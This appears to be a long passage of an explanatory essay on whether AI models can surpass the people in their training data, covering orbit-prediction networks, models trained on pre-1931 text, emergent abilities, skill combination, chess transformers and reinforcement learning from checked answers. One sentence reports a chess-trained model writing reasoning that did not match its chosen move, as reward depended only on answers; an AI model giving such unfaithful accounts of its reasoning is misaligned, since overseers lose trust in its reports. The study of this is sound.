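Papers contain their authors' ideas as well as their results, but a record of planetary positions, like Brahe's journal, contains no ideas to borrow. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system, to predict the next position.

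The network predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). The researchers then tested in three ways whether it had learned the laws behind the orbits.

The researchers first tested how the network generalizes from a few examples. Under Newton's laws, a planet's future depends only on its current state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small data sets in which each label was a simple function of that state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network had learned to use this state, the copies should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. They often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for different ones.

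Next, the researchers trained the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

Finally, they trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true state.

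A possible objection to the force tests is that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a network can't work out the mass, and therefore the force, from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal their masses, and again got a wrong law.

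A model can also fail the force test even if it has read about the law. Three commercial models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly did badly when they had to fill in missing forces from a few examples. They had surely read about Newton's law many times, but the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces. So the test measures whether a model applies a law to a new task, which it may fail to do even if it can state the law.

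### Why the network didn't need Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The network began training with no information about which bins were close together, and it never fully learned this. Without an accurate map of space, it couldn't calculate distances well enough to find a law that depends on them.

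Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that it learned to recover from small errors. What it learned depended on how many positions it received as input. When it received 100, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's description of orbits. When it received only the last two, its activity encoded the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999), as in Newton's description.

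The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured Kepler's description over Newton's deeper one. The researchers got Newton's description only by limiting the network's input, and they chose the limit because they knew that two positions are enough under Newton's laws. They also had to know about force to look for it inside the network, which did not output a law.

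Pooling can't explain the accurate orbits in either study, because the training data contained no human beliefs. Training on prediction can produce skill learned directly from data about the world. The first network could predict the planets of an unfamiliar solar system almost perfectly, which Brahe couldn't have done, although the network had far more data than he did and its data had no measurement errors. But this skill didn't include the general law that lets a physicist answer new kinds of question.

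### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also test whether a model can go beyond the people who wrote its training text by training it only on text from before a certain year and asking it about what came later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model with a 1911 cutoff and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

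The largest published attempt in April 2026 was talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They gave the base model short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how surprising the text was to the model. This measure rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

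A chart like this can't show how well a model predicts events, because later descriptions also use newer words and names. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested models on 2,344 dated events and found that surprise began to rise around each model's cut-off date. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of models trained on classical Chinese, found a rise after 1840 even in a model trained on the later history used for the test. A rise in surprise therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks knowledge of later events.

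Talkie's programming results are more interesting, because nobody in 1930 had seen Python or a digital computer. Levine and colleagues gave the model a few example programs and 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved some, but every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, one example function encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

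Pooling old opinions about Python can't explain this result, because none existed. But the idea that subtraction undoes addition is much older than 1930, and a mathematician of the time could probably have made the same change after seeing the examples. The result shows that the model can use old knowledge in a new setting, which is a much smaller achievement than discovering something new.

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers about the future treat a second world war as unlikely and describe a 2026 of steamships and railways. One would expect such answers from a model that repeats the beliefs of 1930, but Cunningham's two prompts about Venus suggest that a direct question may not reveal everything a model has learned.

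Talkie's training data also contains some later knowledge, because old books can have modern introductions and some documents carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and that the 13-billion-parameter model has learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Claude models also brought modern influence into the chat version's training by judging its answers and taking part in practice conversations. If talkie did describe a later discovery, the researchers would first have to show that the discovery wasn't in its training data.

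Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has made the most direct attempt at rediscovery so far by training a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. 张's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes how Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of the old texts.

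Even the one good answer should be interpreted cautiously, because Hla knew which observations had turned out to matter, and choosing them was a large part of the original discovery. Someone who knows the right theory can also recognize a promising phrase among many bad ones.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that failures like this follow from how language models work. Einstein had very little data that required general relativity, so he couldn't have found it by generalizing from many examples. He had to guess new starting assumptions and then work out what followed from them. Zahavy thinks a language model could work out the consequences but not make the guess. This explains well why general relativity would be so hard to find by fitting data, but it doesn't establish that a network trained on prediction can never make such a guess. Tests of small models with badly scanned training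 data can't settle whether one could.

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version, in which a committee chooses a past breakthrough and gives the system everything known before it and nothing later. A success would mean more for some breakthroughs than for others. Hendrik Lorentz published the central equations of special relativity in 1904, a year before Einstein's paper, so a model that arrived at that theory might only have combined pieces that different people already had. Success with general relativity would be much harder to explain that way.

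## Emergent abilities and the combination of skills

A model could combine what different people already knew to reach an answer that nobody in its data had, as it might with special relativity if its data predated the theory. Language models have also gained some abilities suddenly as they grew, but this alone doesn't show that those abilities can't have come from the people in the data.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

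Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As models get larger, performance stays near the level of guessing and then rises steeply. Extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

One example of an emergent ability is arithmetic. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models got almost nothing right until they reached 13 billion parameters. Another example is judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested. Current models do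 both tasks easily.

### The metric objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such jumps usually come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If each token has the same chance *p* of being right, independently of the others, then

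chance of a fully correct answer = p¹⁰

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

The model improves by only 15 points per token, but its score on whole answers rises by 49. A smaller model with 50% accuracy per token would get all ten right about once in a thousand tries. On a test of 100 questions it would probably score zero and seem to have no ability at all. (Tokens in a real answer aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but they found that the scores of GPT-3 models roughly followed this pattern.)

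Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. A model that gives the right option a probability of 24% and each of three wrong ones about 25.3% gets no credit, but it gets full credit if those probabilities shift to 26% and about 24.7%.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, and the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed examples. Over 92% of the claims there relied on two measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. By choosing a strict enough measure, they also produced sudden "abilities" in image networks, where nobody had reported any.

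Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was falling in models whose scores were still close to chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit could at best partly explain the sudden gains, because such gains also appeared on many classification tasks, where a model only chooses among fixed options.

### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

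A smooth measure can also hide a large error. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 to a sum whose answer is 9724. Measured by tokens, this is a single small error, although the answer is off by 7,000. Someone who needs the sum cares whether the whole answer is right, and on that measure the jump is real even if it has a simple explanation.

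*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found abrupt changes on smooth measures too. It tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters repeatedly during training. On two collections of exam questions and two sets of maths problems, all three models did no better than guessing until their average training loss fell to about 2.2. The exam results followed the same pattern when measured by the probability of the correct option, which has no threshold. Performance then climbed gradually, so only the start of the improvement was sudden.

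Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest that both sides are partly right. They trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed at each size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, some networks learned to handle the longer numbers while others failed, with few in between. The two groups remained distinct on a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually.

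Suppose a network's chance of success is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% at four increasing sizes. A researcher who trains one network at each size will probably see a jump somewhere, but its position will depend partly on luck. Developers seldom train a large model more than once, so they can't tell from their graphs whether a jump reflects luck or a threshold.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in 80 copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting each copy's final layers and training it on a mixture of news and exam questions. With the right mixture, some copies scored near zero on the exam and others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The copies differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format, so the sudden gain in this case involved little new knowledge of the exam subjects.

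The debate continued through 2025 and 2026. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of more than 5,700 models from public leaderboards, which found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks. But pooling models with different designs and training could smooth out jumps that occur at different sizes. Berti and colleagues also describe work by Gu and colleagues in which models learned facts from invented biographies mixed with web text. The amount they learned changed abruptly with model size and with the mixture, even when measured by loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures.

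An ability can also appear suddenly even when the mechanism behind it develops slowly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes networks in which a general method develops alongside memorized answers, and performance jumps when the general method takes over. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it holds up under different measures, questions and prompts, and if researchers can find a new mechanism inside the network. For most of the claimed abilities, nobody has looked for such a mechanism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these gains are.

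The metric objection probably explains many of the early examples, but not all. Even a real jump in ability would not show whether the model had exceeded the people whose data trained it.

### A sudden ability can still be a weak one

Berti and colleagues report that scores on three-digit addition rose from 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters to 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. A careful adult with a pencil gets nearly every such sum right, so even the largest model was worse at addition than many of the people whose writing it had learned from.

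An ability is called emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can be emergent even if everyone in the training data has it. A model can also surpass the best person in its data through steady improvement, with no jump at any size. To tell whether a model has done so, researchers would need to know how well the people in its data do the same task, which the graphs of emergent abilities don't show.

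Emergence bears on the question more directly if larger models become able to combine skills in ways that nobody in the data did.

### More combinations than text

Arora and Goyal (2023) base *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* on this possibility. They assume that understanding a passage takes several skills at once. For example, to understand "The council refused the protesters a permit because they feared violence," a reader has to work out who "they" are, follow the causal link and know something about councils and protests.

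If there are 10,000 such skills, there are about 420 trillion ways to choose four of them. Llama 3's training text has 15 trillion tokens, or 50 billion passages of 300 tokens. Even if every passage used ten skills, and so contained 210 groups of four, the text would cover at most about 2.5% of the combinations. A model that can handle 10% of the combinations must have learned to handle some that were not in its training text.

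Arora and Goyal argue that larger models should learn combinations of skills. Part of a model's loss is unavoidable because writers can often choose between several suitable words. The rest reflects the model's errors in language comprehension, and it falls by about half when the model and its training data are both ten times larger.

Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages. Because each passage mixes skills at random, those errors can't be concentrated on a large share of the skills, which limits how many skills the model can be bad at. Now suppose a tenfold increase in scale halves the error rate to 5%. If we join the passages in pairs, at most 10% of the pairs contain an error. The same calculation, applied to pairs of skills, then guarantees that the larger model is at least as good at pairs as the smaller one was at single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee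 to groups of four.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. One is that skills occur together at random, whereas in real text some go together far more often than others. Another is that the model's mistakes on simple comprehension questions track its avoidable loss. The theory also relies on experiments for the rule for how loss falls with scale. That rule describes loss on text the model has not seen, so it already includes much of the generalization we would like to explain.

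The theory is also hard to apply to the people who wrote the training data, because it concerns how well a model understands passages like theirs. The writer of an ordinary passage could combine the skills it required, so a combination of skills can be new to the model without being beyond those people.

### The Skill-Mix test

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can produce new combinations of skills. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. The model receives a random topic and *k* random skills, and must write a text of at most *k* − 1 sentences on that topic that uses all the skills. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a boast by a duellist who compared his coming victory to an object falling to the ground, which used both metaphor and everyday physics.

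GPT-4 also graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample. A text earned full marks only if it used every skill correctly, kept to the topic and length, and made sense. The table gives the share of combinations for which at least one of three attempts earned full marks. The stricter version left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name.

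| Skills to combine | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 53% | 94% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | not tested | 4% | 36% | 12% |
| 6 | not tested | not tested | 29% | 8% |

To find out how many of the successful combinations could have been in the training data, Yu and colleagues estimated how often each would occur by chance:

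expected occurrences = (frequency of a skill)ᵏ × (frequency of the topic) × (number of sentences)

In a public collection of text with at most 50 billion sentences, the average skill had a frequency of at most 1.44% and the average topic 0.22%. At these frequencies, a combination of five skills and a topic would occur about 0.07 times, so at most 7% of such combinations were in the data. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the data, more than 40% of its successes were on new combinations. With six skills, at most 0.1% of the combinations were in the data and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all its successes were on new combinations.

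OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, which may be larger than this collection. With ten times as many sentences, the estimate would no longer show that any of the five-skill successes were new, but it would still show that most of the six-skill successes were. The calculation also assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. If people who use one rhetorical device tend to use several, the combinations could occur much more often than estimated.

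The six-skill result is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 could write things unlike anything in its data, but much weaker evidence that it had exceeded the people who wrote that data. The researchers took a short version of the test with four skills and needed over seven minutes per question, but they give no scores that would allow a comparison with the best human writers. Perhaps nobody had ever combined a red herring, a metaphor and four other skills in a text about sewing, but a good writer probably could. GPT-4 was also a chat model, so something other than imitating the original training text may explain its success.

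### Facts that no single expert could supply

Abreu and colleagues designed an experiment with questions that no demonstrator could answer. They reused their world of invented facts, but each simulated expert now knew a single field and wrote only true statements about it. Denoising couldn't help because the experts made no errors to average away.

Each test question required two facts from different fields. For example, a question might be what award the screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis received. One expert knows who the screenwriter is, another knows which award that person received, and no expert knows both. To show the model what such questions look like, the researchers included 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both steps.

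After training, a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters had learned the single facts almost perfectly, but it got only 34% of the new two-step facts right. Shortcuts such as always naming the most common answer of the right type would get about 20%. More two-step examples steadily raised the score, but the supply of such examples is limited to facts that individual experts can join themselves. Describing the single facts in more varied language raised accuracy to 37%, but rephrasing the two-step examples made no difference.

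The model did much better, with over 60% accuracy, when it wrote down the middle step, in this case the screenwriter's name, before the answer. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into selection, because at least one expert knows each step. Selection can't make a model better than the best expert at either step, but by chaining steps from different experts, the model can give a final answer that none of them could have given.

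Even a score of 34% counts as exceeding the demonstrators, since an expert who lacks one of the facts can do little better than the 20% shortcut. This is also the clearest case so far of a model beating the best demonstrator on each question. But the standard is also low because two experts who talked to each other would get every answer right.

Abreu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a model would learn to combine facts. A model could memorize every two-step example separately, or it could store each single fact once and look up two in a row. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should learn the second once two-step examples outnumber single facts by enough to offset the added complexity of joining them. The experiment had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 single facts. Unless joining facts adds a lot of complexity, the theory predicts a result much better than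 34%, so real training may not favour the simpler solution as strongly as the theory assumes.

### The compositionality gap

Earlier researchers had found similar failures in ordinary language models. According to Abreu and colleagues, a 2023 study by Press and colleagues measured how often models answer a combined question wrongly despite answering its parts correctly. This share, called the compositionality gap, didn't shrink as models grew. In the invented world, where the model could recall almost every individual fact, the gap was about 66% when it answered directly and less than 40% when it wrote out the middle step.

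This is hard to reconcile with the most optimistic reading of Arora and Goyal, in which models acquire combined skills soon after single ones as they grow. The two aren't strictly inconsistent, because the theory covers only combinations that occur in text like the training data, and answering a question about two facts that nobody has connected is a different task.

According to Abreu and colleagues, a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues found that larger models got better at recalling the first fact but not at using it to find the second. This suggests that the difficulty lies in the second step. To answer directly, a network has to do both lookups in a single pass. If it writes out the first result, it can read that result back and do the lookups one at a time.

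More varied examples may help as well. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Abramov and colleagues added facts to the training data for multi-step questions. The models learned to combine facts long after the training loss had stopped falling. So the gap isn't a fixed limit of these networks, although ordinary training text may seldom contain enough examples of the right kind.

All these questions tell the model which facts to combine. A question about a screenwriter's award, for example, names both steps, so the model only has to carry them out. A scientist looking for a new result usually doesn't know which facts to combine, and writing out the steps helps less when nobody knows what they are.

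### Chess positions unlike the training data

Games allow a different test, because a network can know all the rules and still have to apply them in positions it has never seen. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network on Stockfish's best moves from ChessBench, after removing every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the network on positions of that kind and on stranger ones.

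| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than usual | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had no list of legal moves to choose from, so it had learned how the pieces move well enough to apply the rules on boards unlike any in its data. The quality of its moves fell more than its ability to follow the rules. Part of the drop in agreement with Stockfish is misleading, because a starting position has many good moves and the network may have chosen a different one. On puzzles with only one good move, it found Stockfish's move 67.7% of the time with unfamiliar pieces and 70.5% of the time with familiar ones. But on the boards full of knights, it probably did little better than choosing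 a legal move at random.

The difference is clearer in whole games. In standard chess, the network finished about 115 rating points above Stockfish at skill level 2, a much weakened setting. In Chess960 (Fischer random chess), it finished about 124 points below the same opponent. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last, behind five weakened versions of a related engine. But it won 76 of its 250 Horde games as Black, which must capture all the pawns to win, a goal the network had never trained on.

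The network's drop in performance in Chess960 mostly disappeared against opponents on Lichess. It was rated 1550 in standard chess, ahead of 48.5% of players, and 1571 in Chess960, ahead of 42.9%. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar openings and patterns, so shuffling the pieces weakens them too, whereas Stockfish searches for good moves in the same way from any position.

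The network in this experiment copied Stockfish at full strength. It could recombine the rules of chess in new positions, but it was still far weaker than Stockfish in every variant. It was only an average player even in standard chess, so a stronger network might adapt its strategy better.

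## Training on success instead of imitation

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved problems that none of the people whose writing they learned from had been able to solve. Developers train such systems to imitate people, but they also train them on whether the systems' own attempts succeed, and then let them search for hours or days before answering. Researchers disagree about how much each of these contributes to the systems' skill.

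### Problems that nobody had solved

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition involves three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices. About 25 years ago, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that the time needed to solve the problem must grow exponentially with *n*.

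On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's algorithm counts all the solutions exactly in subexponential time, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, *n*. If the exponent grew like the square root of *n*, 10,000 variables would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found the proof on October 16 and that the proof checker Lean confirmed it the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its own model discovered the core algorithm without human input, also on October 16.

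Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT who had long doubted the hypothesis in public, told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). So the models could have read that the hypothesis might be false, but nobody had written down an algorithm that showed it was.

NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the second problem with a two-by-two table of numbers, *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*. The table's determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each has more than six billion terms. Mathematicians have a shortcut for the determinant, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. On November 23, Anthropic published a proof of this conjecture, which is known as VP ≠ VNP. OpenAI published a proof with a different approach about six hours later, according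 to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Proving the conjecture requires ruling out every possible shortcut, which is usually much harder than finding one. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

On these two questions, the models meet even the super-strong grade, because no person had answered either one. Choosing open problems favours the models, though, since a model that solves one beats everyone on it, however many others it fails. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6, but a list of successes doesn't show how many problems the models tried.

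The models may still have been combining things that people knew. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's work on mathematics, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". It had applied known tools where people had not thought to use them. In the same article, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suggests that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Pooling experts' judgments cannot correct a false belief that most of them share. A model that only imitates experts would tend to act on the same belief, while a model trained to produce valid proofs is not rewarded for agreeing with them.

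AI may also be creating general mathematical tools. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points to one sign of this, a framework based on the geometry of tensors that several of the November results share.

### What the companies have said about these systems

OpenAI and Anthropic have said more about how they ran these systems than about how they trained them. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company described the model it used only as an internal one "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents running on this model worked on the problem.

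Anthropic describes one such search in more detail. An employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, before a proof found with AI settled it in November. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new lower bound, but not a proof. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens. Search while the model is running is therefore a third source of skill, besides imitation and reinforcement learning, as it was for AlphaGo.

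Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining creates a model's abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then "elicit" them. His evidence is that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began when it switched to a model that predicted text better. But this isn't a controlled comparison, because the newer model may also have had more or better reinforcement learning.

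### How a model learns from right and wrong answers

Training on success usually starts with a model that already imitates people and a set of problems whose answers a program can check. The program may compare a number with the known answer, run tests on a piece of code or pass a proof to Lean. For each problem, the model writes several attempts, and the checker gives each a score of 1 or 0. A common method called GRPO then compares each attempt with the others:

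advantage of an attempt = its score − the average score of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, so the right attempts have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores. The software then adjusts the network to make every token in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The changed model writes new attempts, and the process repeats.

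The scores don't depend on what people would have written, so a model that tries every move and learns from the results will shift towards the good move even in the lopsided version of Ann and Ben's chess position, where the losing move was the most common.

The method needs some successes to learn from. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, give this as the reason earlier attempts to teach language models chess by reinforcement learning failed. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in eight. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that chance falls to 0.08%.

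Training on success also provides much less information per token than imitation. Imitation corrects the model at every token, but a model trained on success may write a very long solution and learn only whether it was right. That result carries at most 1 bit of information, or 0.14 bits if the model succeeds 2% of the time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that on the hardest tasks, the model gets less than 1 bit per million tokens generated. A model seems unlikely to acquire much factual knowledge this way, but it can acquire skill. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and reached a superhuman level at Go, though it played millions of games and also learned from its own search.

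### Does success add ability or bring it out?

Researchers often approach this question with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one try. Its chance of solving a given problem at least once in 100 tries is then 87%. Now suppose reinforcement learning turns it into a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its score with one try rises from 2% to 60%, but its score with 100 tries falls from 87% to 60%. The training makes the model far more useful but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

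*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without reinforcement learning on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The models with reinforcement learning did better when both had few tries, but the base models overtook them when both had many. The trained models mostly gave solutions that the base models were already fairly likely to produce. A model that learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions, however, could solve problems it could not solve before. On this evidence, imitation adds ability and reinforcement learning makes it reliable, which is close to the opposite of what Silver and Sutton expect.

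Some of the base models' success may be luck. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,000 times has a 63% chance of being right at least once. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and, for most of the problems, found at least one solution with sound reasoning, so luck is not the whole explanation.

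A base model gives some probability to every possible text, including every proof, so whether it already has an ability depends on how many tries one allows. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It would need about 10³⁰ tries to write the whole proof. If training on shorter problems raised its accuracy to 99% per step, it would succeed 37% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice it would never have completed the proof. Reinforcement learning could therefore make a model more skilled than everyone in its data even if it only made existing skills more reliable.

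In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argue that earlier experiments stopped too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. On many tasks it outperformed the starting model even when both had many tries, and it solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed every time. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the starting model was already good, the gains were small or disappeared as the number of tries grew. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so it may have had the skills needed for the problems it always failed, without being able to apply them.

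More recent evidence from chess supports the sceptical side. Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network by rewarding it for good results, and it learned no puzzle solutions to which it had previously given a very low probability. But the training was short and discouraged large departures from the original network's choices.

The best public evidence for the largest models is the history of OpenAI's losses, which also supports the other side. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. That progress was large. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes estimates from the research group METR that GPT-4 could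 complete programming tasks that take a person 4 minutes, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take 3 hours.

Other developers' models also improved faster as companies turned to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

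Neither history is enough to distinguish learning from elicitation, because both would produce better models at the same loss. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer after GPT-4, which could hide some improvement in pretraining. Pretraining probably still matters, since the loss has fallen sharply again from GPT-5.3 onward, and the mathematical breakthroughs came after that. Most plausibly, the two kinds of training multiply each other's effects, because better prediction gives reinforcement learning more good attempts to reward. A decisive test would be to give the base model behind one of the new proofs the same checker and computing budget, and see whether it ever found the proof.

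### Teaching language models to reason about chess

Chess lets researchers control what a language model learns before reinforcement learning starts, because ordinary text contains little detailed chess reasoning. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) first trained a general model with 7 billion parameters to imitate various kinds of chess data, then rewarded it for good answers to tasks such as choosing the best of five moves.

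Two kinds of data worked best. One gave only the best move in each position, and the other gave the best line of four to six moves, counting both sides' moves, with an estimate of how much the line gained. After reinforcement learning, models trained on either kind played about equally well. But the model trained on single moves often wrote reasoning that didn't match the move it chose. This is understandable, because the reward depended on the answer, not the reasoning. The model trained on whole lines gave reasoning consistent with its moves, and its training was more stable.

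Training the model on descriptions of an engine's search in ordinary sentences made it worse. Dionisopoulos and colleagues think the text had too many stock phrases relative to its useful content, the moves and their values. They also found that measurements taken before reinforcement learning, such as how often a model made false statements about the board, predicted how good it would be afterwards. This supports the view that earlier training determines much of what reinforcement learning can bring out. Still, reinforcement learning reduced those false statements and substantially improved the moves.

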